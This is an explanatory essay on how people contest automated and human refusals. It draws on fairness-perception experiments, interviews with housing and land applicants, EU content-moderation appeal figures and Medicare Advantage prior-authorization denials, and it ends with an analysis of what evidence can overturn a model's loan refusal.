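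The table shows how much each type of reason raised the fairness rating, compared with a letter that gave none.

| Reason given | Decision by a person | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Cause of the refusal in this case | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |

The empty reason had nearly half the effect of a specific one when a person made the decision, and about a quarter when a computer did. In the university case, when a person decided, participants rated the empty reason as fairer than the general rule, and specific reasons did not score significantly higher than the empty one.

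Specific reasons still had the largest effect overall, so participants were paying attention to the content. With these reasons, people rated automated decisions almost as fair as human ones, with a gap of only about 0.2 points, compared with 0.58 when no reasons were given. This implies that an authority that wants the public to accept automation should explain individual cases. But participants could not check whether the daycare centres were really full, so a false reason would presumably have received the same rating. Ms L. would be better able to check, and would have more reason to try.

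### Loan refusals and advice

In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had turned them down for a home loan. Each participant read all five rejection letters in random order. One letter gave no reason, two gave an insufficient income or bank balance as the reason, and two included advice that a 10 per cent higher income or a 10 per cent smaller loan would improve the chances next time.

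Participants rated the fairness of the unexplained refusal at 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the other four letters averaged 3.13. Letters with advice scored about 0.3 points higher than those that only named a cause. Everyone saw all five letters, so the one without a reason may have looked worse by comparison. Langer and Valera also point out that the advice contained more information about the system, so participants may have valued a better understanding of it rather than the chance to act.

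The advice to borrow less seemed easier to follow than the advice to earn more, but it unexpectedly made the bank less attractive to participants. People who need a certain amount to buy a house may not appreciate being told to ask for less.

Langer and Valera treat explanations as a way to soften people's reactions and protect an organisation's image. That is reasonable for a bank whose decisions are sound, but a bank with a faulty model would benefit just as much from the same letters. The letters named the types of data the applicant had provided but not the values, so applicants could not have used them to spot an error in their data. Earlier studies had less consistent results. Langer and Valera cite some in which explanations improved people's reactions, others in which they made no difference, and one in which they made reactions worse.

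### Having a right to appeal

Letters like these do not show whether people care more about the information or about being able to act on it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) varied both in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people recruited online to read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants saw an explanation of how much each fact had counted and what would have led to approval. Some read that a bank employee checked cases in which the algorithm's output was uncertain. Kim either had no right to appeal, could object and supply new information, or could ask for a new decision by a different person.

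Explanations and appeals improved different kinds of perceived fairness. Participants were more satisfied with the information Kim had received when it included an explanation, and this accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in their ratings that the other factors left unexplained. They rated the procedure more highly when Kim had the right to appeal, which accounted for 14 per cent on the same measure. Ratings of the procedure predicted whether participants considered the whole process fair better than ratings of the information did. A bank that provides a clear explanation but no appeal is therefore likely to leave people dissatisfied with the procedure, which matters more to them.

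Having an employee check uncertain cases made no measurable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times more likely if the check had no effect than if it had one. Such checks may still be useful, since participants only read a description of one and never saw it catch an error.

Participants felt that Kim had little say, even with a right to appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object, and −0.65 with a new decision by another person. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero.

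Participants also did not see an appeal as more valuable when it came with an explanation. This is surprising, because Kim would find it hard to argue against a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But participants did not have to write the appeal, and they might have rated the right to appeal much lower if they had tried to write one without knowing those reasons.

In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest. Nearly half mentioned the facts the bank had used and how it had weighted them, and ten objected to the use of AI itself. Like the German consumers who asked what their flat had to do with their finances, these people questioned whether the rules were reasonable. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people in this position need to know why it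 is acceptable to decide that way, as well as how the system works.

### Understanding a decision

People can consider a decision fair without understanding it, or understand it and still consider it unfair. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), people who found an explanation easy to understand tended to be more satisfied with the information, but were not significantly more likely to think the procedure fair. The correlation between ease of understanding and procedural fairness was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between procedural fairness and trust. With just under 60 participants, the study was too small to reliably detect a moderate connection. But in the much larger German experiment, ratings of understandability and fairness were closely related.

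Both studies asked people how understandable they found the explanations, but to learn whether people understand a decision, researchers have to test them. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave 252 Americans a series of invented loan refusals with counterfactual explanations. Half the participants saw exact values, such as an income of $854. The others saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and the system would approve any application that fell within all the ranges.

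Participants then answered twelve questions. They had to choose the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on a new application, and identify which fact about an approved applicant would be most likely to reverse the decision if it changed. People given ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people given exact values. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a chart made no clear difference to these scores, although people with charts finished about two minutes sooner than those with sentences.

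An applicant who sees only an exact value has to guess whether nearby values would get the same decision. Of the 125 people who saw exact values, 45 said they chose answers by how close an application came to the suggested one. Closeness is unreliable because a model can approve an income of $854 and refuse one of $900. Ranges did better partly because they contain more of the information needed to answer the questions, but a real applicant would benefit from that information too.

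People with ranges also rated their understanding of the system higher, at 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49. Those who felt more confident generally did better on the test, but self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in test scores, so many people misjudged how much they had understood. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite a study of college admissions in which explanations improved people's test results without making them feel that they understood more.

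A person can learn exactly when a model approves loans without noticing that it is wrong about her, so a good score on a test of understanding may not mean that she can contest a decision. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations helped people predict what a model would do but made them worse at detecting its mistakes. If people who receive automated decisions react the same way, an explanation could help them understand the model but make them less able to contest a wrong decision.

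### Imagined refusals and online participants

None of the people in these experiments had lost a case, a loan or a daycare place. This distorts the results, but it is hard to know in which direction. Someone facing a real refusal would probably read the letter more carefully, and the phrase "the applicable regulations" might annoy her. Langer and Valera expect useful advice to matter more in real life, because people need it. But someone who has just lost her home may be too exhausted to use advice that seemed helpful to a person answering a questionnaire.

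The intention to appeal is especially hard to interpret. In the Dublin study, participants indicated it by choosing a number on a scale. A real appeal can involve deadlines, forms and legal fees, and the records of American health insurers show that people do not pursue most of the appeals they could make. Explanations might therefore reduce actual appeals by less than they reduce intentions, because many of the people they discourage would never have appealed, and they might increase appeals among people who were willing but didn't know what to write.

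The online samples leave out many of the people who would find it hardest to appeal. VanNostrand and colleagues accepted only native English speakers who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks on the recruitment website and had an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Of the participants who read about Kim, 60 per cent had a university degree. These participants are used to reading instructions and filling in forms. The German sample was more representative, but it still included only people who answer online surveys.

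### Appeals over land and housing

Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people who had faced real refusals. In villages near Chennai in southern India, they interviewed members of the Irula, an Indigenous community, who were applying for deeds to the land they needed to build houses. In two cities near Boston, they interviewed people seeking or trying to keep public housing or help with rent. They also spoke to the officials who made the decisions and to the lawyers, case managers and charity workers who helped applicants. There were 44 interviewees, according to Harvard CRCS's summary of the project, *Contestability on the Margins*.

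Officials made these decisions without algorithms, so the interviews cannot show how people respond to an automated refusal. They do show what happens after someone receives an explanation and has to act on it.

One woman near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, successfully appealed a housing authority's decision to deny her priority without understanding the reason for it. Her case manager understood the reason and guided her through the process. When the researchers asked if she knew the reason, she answered, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." She also said she would not appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody.

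Another woman was losing the housing voucher that helped pay her rent. She came to understand that she had no legal defence, but she had faced an intimidating hearing alone. She said that with someone to represent her, she would have "at least left with my dignity and my self worth". An explanation of the decision would not have given her these. Her case fits the argument that an appeal can have value apart from correcting errors.

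People who knew why they had been refused often still did not know how to respond. A lawyer described tenants who responded to a complaint by apologising and promising it would not happen again. A lawyer would instead tell the housing authority that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that her doctor would review her medication to prevent the problem recurring. American law can require a housing authority to make reasonable accommodation for a disability, but tenants may not know that their circumstances count as a defence. A letter that gave the complaint as the reason would be accurate but would not mention this defence. Karusala and colleagues suggest that explanations could list common defences, or the kinds of background information that have helped others.

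Some people never got to argue their case. Applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, which could be too short for someone living in a shelter or unable to read English. One woman had followed up on her application for about ten years when she learned her name was no longer on the list, and the staff told her to reapply. In India, people applying alone often had to pay bribes before officials would acknowledge an application, and officials might later claim they had never received it. Charity workers therefore told families to keep copies, and asked officials to sign and date them at every visit.

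Fear also kept people from complaining. The Irula applicants depended on officials who could punish them, and residents of one village believed that their council leader had moved them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. Applicants were more willing to complain as a group. In one case, a senior official had repeatedly refused widows' benefits to women whose husbands had disappeared, because the women had no death certificates. The reason was clear and accurate, but it was unreasonable to demand a death certificate from someone whose husband was missing. The women went to the official's office together, the press reported it, and the women got their benefit cards immediately.

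Human review did not solve these problems, because the reviewer was often another official whom applicants feared or could not persuade. In both countries, applicants did better when they had help from someone who knew the rules and had some standing with the authorities. Mireia Yurrita and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and they similarly wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible.

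A lawyer near Boston was preparing a case against an algorithmic screening tool that landlords used to reject tenants, sometimes for no apparent reason. Housing charities helped find people the tool had rejected. The investigation included testing which kinds of application the tool accepted or refused, and whether landlords and the screening company responded to appeals. Testing the tool with different applications resembles what Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. A rejected tenant could hardly have organised the investigation alone.

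Two years before the Dublin results, Karusala and colleagues suggested investigating whether some features of explanations, such as the level of detail, make people less likely to contest a decision. Their own interviews could not establish this. The team found many of the applicants through charities, lawyers and case managers, so the sample probably underrepresented people who had received a refusal and given up without help. To learn how many people give up, and how many of them would have won an appeal, researchers need records of all refusals as well as appeals.

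## Appeals against content removals and health insurance denials

Published figures cover both refusals and appeals in two large systems. In the European Union, online platforms make billions of decisions a year to remove or restrict what people post. In the United States, private health insurers decide tens of millions of times a year, before a patient receives a treatment, whether they will pay for it. Both the platforms and the insurers must give reasons for an unwelcome decision, and the people affected can appeal.

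Software makes some of these decisions, but nobody knows exactly what share. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed 630 million decisions that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok classed 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. X classed almost none of its decisions as automated but reported making practically all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. Facebook and Instagram listed no fully automated decisions in the EU's public database, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. Platforms and regulators were still discussing such inconsistencies on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*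 (2026). American health insurers do not have to publish the share of their decisions that is automated.

### What a platform owes its users

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must give the grounds for the decision, such as illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms, disclose any use of automated means, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The platform also files a version of each statement in a public database run by the European Commission, as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) explains.

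A user who disagrees can complain through the platform's internal system. She can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, usually for free, or go to court. The independent body's decision is not binding, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

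Some users have had trouble finding or using the internal systems. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, legally binding and gave the company four months to make it easier to report content and challenge decisions (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) considers the improvements superficial and says they leave problems such as unjustified account suspensions unsolved.

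### Complaints to the platforms

In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the internal systems, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, about 30 per cent (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). Most of these disputes are probably about company rules rather than the law, since 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms.

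The Commission's announcement does not give the share of all decisions that users contested. The blogger kamanda, in *The Hidden Patterns in 10 Billion Content Moderation Decisions*, counted over 10 billion decisions by 154 platforms in six months. If that half-year was typical, platforms made about 40 billion decisions in two years and users contested about 0.4 per cent of them. The share is probably higher on social media. At the rate Trujillo and colleagues found, the eight largest social platforms would file about 2.5 billion decisions in two years. Even if all 165 million complaints were about these eight, users would have contested less than 7 per cent of their decisions.

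Both estimates depend on a database with large gaps. YouTube's report for the second half of 2025 lists about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contains only about 170,000. If other platforms also leave out decisions, users contest an even smaller share than estimated.

### Outside reviewers without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified dispute bodies and covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed content. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, or 72 per cent, the platform had not sent the content within 30 days, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default.

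A default decision contains no finding about whether the user broke a rule, and the platform is free to ignore it. Most default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the material for fewer than 150. In some cases they said they could not find the content, although the user had given all the agreed details. In others they sent only the short description from the user's profile. A reviewer who has not seen the post cannot judge whether "hate speech" was a good reason for a suspension.

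If default decisions count as defeats for the platform, the centre disagreed with platforms in 88 per cent of its decisions, compared with 59 per cent of the 2,907 disputes in which it reviewed the content. Within that group, it disagreed with 52 per cent of removals and 63 per cent of decisions to leave up reported content. Campaign groups filed large batches of complaints about racist and antisemitic content that platforms had left up, according to Courthouse News, so these disputes are not a typical sample of moderation decisions. The centre disagreed with the platform in 35 per cent of the few suspension cases it could review.

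Other dispute bodies have similar difficulties. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five bodies, including User Rights in Berlin, where Eder and Russo work. Two thirds of User Rights' decisions on restricted content rested on missing information instead of a full review. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with around 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists the exchange of case information as one of five main problem areas.

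Appeals can work when the reviewer has the disputed material, as in one of the centre's successful cases. A Czech photographer had posted an artistic nude on Facebook with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require, and Meta removed it. The centre compared the photograph with the rules and recommended restoring it for adults, which Meta did in March 2026.

### Denials of treatment in Medicare Advantage

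Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before some expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay.

In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy organisation KFF analyses figures that insurers report to the government. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. A partial denial might approve 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 93 of those 115.

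Insurers differed widely. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6 per cent of denials and won 51 per cent of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of the denials its members appealed. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and insurance staff may settle disagreements before a formal denial.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. The rise in the denial rate from 7.7 per cent in 2024 may come largely from the method. The 2025 figures cover only the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members instead of its number of requests. This weighting raises the average when insurers with fewer requests per member deny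 a larger share of them, as KFF found they tended to do in the 2024 data. For example, if two insurers have equally many members, and one receives one request per member and denies 17 per cent while the other receives three per member and denies 5 per cent, the average weighted by members is 11 per cent, but the two insurers together deny only 8 per cent of requests.

Since January 2026, a federal rule has required these insurers to give a specific reason when they deny a request for anything other than a drug. The rule also gives them 7 days instead of 14 to decide standard requests. A doctor can work out which document to send from a reason such as "no record of six weeks of physiotherapy", but not from "not medically necessary". The 2025 figures predate this change, so they can't show whether specific reasons lead to more appeals or more successful ones.

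Little is known about how insurers use algorithms. Half of all standard requests get an answer within about a day, and KFF attributes this partly to artificial intelligence and electronic systems. But fast answers do not show that software denies requests, because an insurer could automate the easy approvals and leave the rest to its staff. In June 2025 a group of insurers promised to issue more of their approvals immediately. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of such technology. Since January 2026 the government has also been testing AI in six states for some decisions in traditional Medicare, which it runs itself.

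### What reversals say about unappealed denials

Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials, because people choose which ones to appeal. A doctor who knows that a patient clearly qualifies for a treatment has more reason to appeal than one who made a doubtful request. So if four in five appeals succeed, we can't infer that about four in five of the other denials were also wrong.

The table shows two invented situations that both produce the real totals for 2024.

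| Of 1,000 denials | People appeal mostly strong cases | People appeal at random |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail on appeal | 130 | 807 |
| Would fail, and people appeal | 93 | 93 |
| Would stand on appeal | 870 | 193 |
| Would stand, but people appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Unappealed denials that would fail | 37 of 885 (4%) | 714 of 885 (81%) |

More generally, let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. The share of all denials that insurers would reverse if everyone appealed lies between

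a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The lower limit applies if every unappealed denial would stand, and the upper limit applies if every one would be overturned. With a = 0.115 and r = 0.807, the limits are 9.3 and 97.8 per cent. Without further information, one can therefore infer very little from the appeal figures about the 885 denials that nobody appealed.

The same reasoning applies to content removals. TikTok reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6 per cent, so by its own measure about 24 of every 1,000 automated actions are mistakes. Suppose users contest half of these mistakes and 3 per cent of the 976 correct actions. TikTok would then receive about 41 complaints and reverse 12 decisions, or 29 per cent, close to the rate the Commission reports for all platforms. A reversal rate of 30 per cent is therefore compatible with very few mistakes, though a company's assessment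 of its own accuracy is weak evidence that it makes so few.

Some of KFF's data fit the idea that people choose strong cases to appeal. In traditional Medicare in 2022, suppliers and patients appealed 1.5 per cent of denials for certain medical equipment and won 64 per cent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 per cent and won 26 per cent. But hospital outpatient services do not fit the pattern, because 6.6 per cent of denials led to appeals and only 22 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

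The trend in Medicare Advantage, however, suggests that many unappealed denials would also be overturned on appeal. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent, and more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded every year. If people had been appealing only their strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen noticeably, but it remained stable. This is only a hint, because membership and the insurers' rules changed over the same period.

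A successful appeal also does not prove that the original decision was a mistake. Suppose a doctor requests a knee operation and forgets to attach the scan. The insurer denies the request, then approves it when the doctor appeals with the scan. The patient needed the operation and lost time, but the insurer may have judged the incomplete file correctly. KFF raises this possibility, but nobody can tell how often it happens because insurers do not have to report why they reversed a denial.

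The rules for appeals can also affect the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces have no such automatic review. In 2025, Medicaid plans reversed 47 per cent of appealed denials and marketplace plans reversed 43 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers examine their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will check. If so, a higher reversal rate partly reflects better reviews rather than worse initial decisions.

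A regulator could settle much of this by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials, first with the original file and then with the complete medical record. With a sample of 400, the regulator could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about 5 percentage points. Comparing the two reviews would separate the insurer's mistakes from gaps in the file. The results would also help interpret the experiments on people's intention to appeal.

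### When an explanation reveals an error nearby

Appeal statistics can't show whether the decision in a particular person's case was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues try to establish what evidence would be strong enough to overturn such a decision, and argue that the usual explanations of AI models do not provide that evidence.

Their main example uses the records of 1,000 German borrowers. They trained a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and looked for the smallest change that would have led to approval. The tree refused one applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more. The attribution method LIME also found that asking for more money improved her chances.

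This looks absurd, because a larger loan is normally harder to repay. The applicant could reasonably conclude that the model has made a mistake, but not that the mistake was refusing her. The tree might have been right to refuse a loan of 1,344 and wrong to approve one of 1,382.

The following example adapts a simple mathematical version of this argument by Freiesleben and colleagues. Each applicant has a score from 0 to 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. By mistake, its model doubles every score below 0.5. An applicant with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved with a score of 0.26, which the model doubles to 0.52. Two such similar applicants should get the same decision, so she has found a real error. But an applicant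 with a 26 per cent chance of repaying should also be refused, so the error is in that approval and her own refusal was correct.

LIME can establish even less. If it shows that a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment, some of the estimates for applicants similar to this one are probably wrong, but every decision about those applicants may still be right. For example, an applicant whose estimate is 0.80 when it should be 0.60 would be approved either way.

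An error near an applicant is also unsurprising, because the German tree correctly classified only 68 per cent of the applicants on whom the researchers tested it. Many of those it classified correctly must therefore be similar to applicants it misclassified.

The strange result about the larger loan is still useful by Huang and Grote's looser standard, because it justifies a review of the applicant's file. Whether the refusal should stand depends on what the reviewer finds.

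### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. Ruth's case can illustrate each. The invented lender refused her because her estimate of 0.87 was below its cut-off of 0.90.

The simplest kind of appeal is over wrong data. Ruth's file contains two missed payments, one of which is someone else's. The lender corrects the file and runs the network again, which now gives an estimate of 0.93. The lender can hardly reply that this estimate might be wrong, since it trusted the same network when it refused her. Ruth still has to prove the correct facts. Freiesleben and colleagues, like Huang and Grote, recommend letting people see their data and query the model a limited number of times.

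A fact the model doesn't use can also change the decision, even when everything in the file is correct. Suppose Ruth has just signed a permanent employment contract, which is not among the network's forty inputs. Of 100 applicants who resemble her on those inputs, 87 repay. Twenty of the 100 have a permanent contract, and 19 of those repay, compared with 68 of the other 80. With the contract, Ruth's probability of repaying is 0.95 and she should get the loan. The original estimate of 0.87 was right given what the lender knew. In practice, a lender would seldom have such exact figures for a fact its model ignores, so Ruth would have to argue about how much the contract matters.

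Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that decisions based on more facts contain no more mistakes on average, provided the lender knows the true probabilities. As stated, the theorem counts every mistake equally, which is appropriate for a cut-off of 0.5 but not for the 0.90 that Ruth's lender uses. If 100 applicants each have a 0.91 probability of repaying, the lender approves them all, and 9 default. A new fact then divides them into 50 with a probability of 0.94 and 50 with 0.88. The lender now refuses the second 50, of whom 44 would have repaid, and makes 47 mistakes instead of 9. The lender is still better off, because a cut-off of 0.90 implies that one default is as bad as nine lost customers, and by that measure its losses fall from 81 to 71. The argument for considering new facts therefore still holds, but it does not guarantee fewer wrong refusals.

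The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks on the same data in the same way, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting weights. All are about equally accurate, but 40 would approve Ruth and 60 would refuse her. If approval is correct, 60 per cent of the networks are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 per cent are. Whichever it is, a network picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong:

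chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

This is a good reason to say that the refusal was partly luck, but a weaker reason to reverse it, because most of the networks still refused Ruth, and Freiesleben and colleagues do not say how much disagreement should be enough. If only one network in 100 approved her, the formula would give a minimum of 1 per cent, which would be unlikely to persuade the lender. Agreement between models does not prove that a decision is correct either. In the pneumonia study, different types of model learned the same misleading pattern about asthma, and training more of them would probably not have exposed it.

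Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. Their case is strongest for wrong data and neglected facts, since people can obtain a copy of their data, have errors corrected and express their point of view about an automated decision. It is weaker for disagreement between models, because the share of equally good models that disagree looks very much like information on a model's scientific reliability. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the GDPR gives people no right to such information.

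### Applying the three kinds to the appeals

Health insurance fits the scheme quite well. A missing scan is a neglected fact, and a wrongly entered diagnosis is wrong data. A doctor can correct either on appeal, which may be why so many appeals succeed. The insurer's stated reason can also be useful without being evidence of a mistake. A doctor who reads "no record of six weeks of physiotherapy" knows what proof to look for. Disagreement between models is harder to apply, because nobody outside the insurers knows how often a model contributes to a denial. If a person decides, the nearest equivalent would be a second opinion from an equally qualified doctor.

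The Czech photographer's case fits less well. Facebook had the correct photograph, no fact about it was missing, and nobody needed to compare several models. The reviewer looked at the picture, read the rule and saw that Meta had applied it wrongly.

The scheme leaves out this kind of evidence because it starts from decisions like loans. Nobody can observe at the time whether a borrower will repay, so applicants need indirect evidence that the prediction was wrong. But a competent person can often judge directly whether a photograph breaks a published rule or a patient meets an insurer's written criteria. In such cases, a fresh examination can be enough to overturn the decision. Some posts do need extra facts, for example that a violent image comes from a news report, but the scheme would already count these as neglected facts.

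None of this evidence would help a photographer who objects to Facebook's rule against unblurred nudes. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such objections aside. They also assume that a lender or a school wants to decide correctly and will change its mind when it sees good evidence. They leave open who should supply that evidence when the two sides' interests conflict. In the disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms held the posts that a reviewer needed to see, and in the vast majority of cases they did not provide them.
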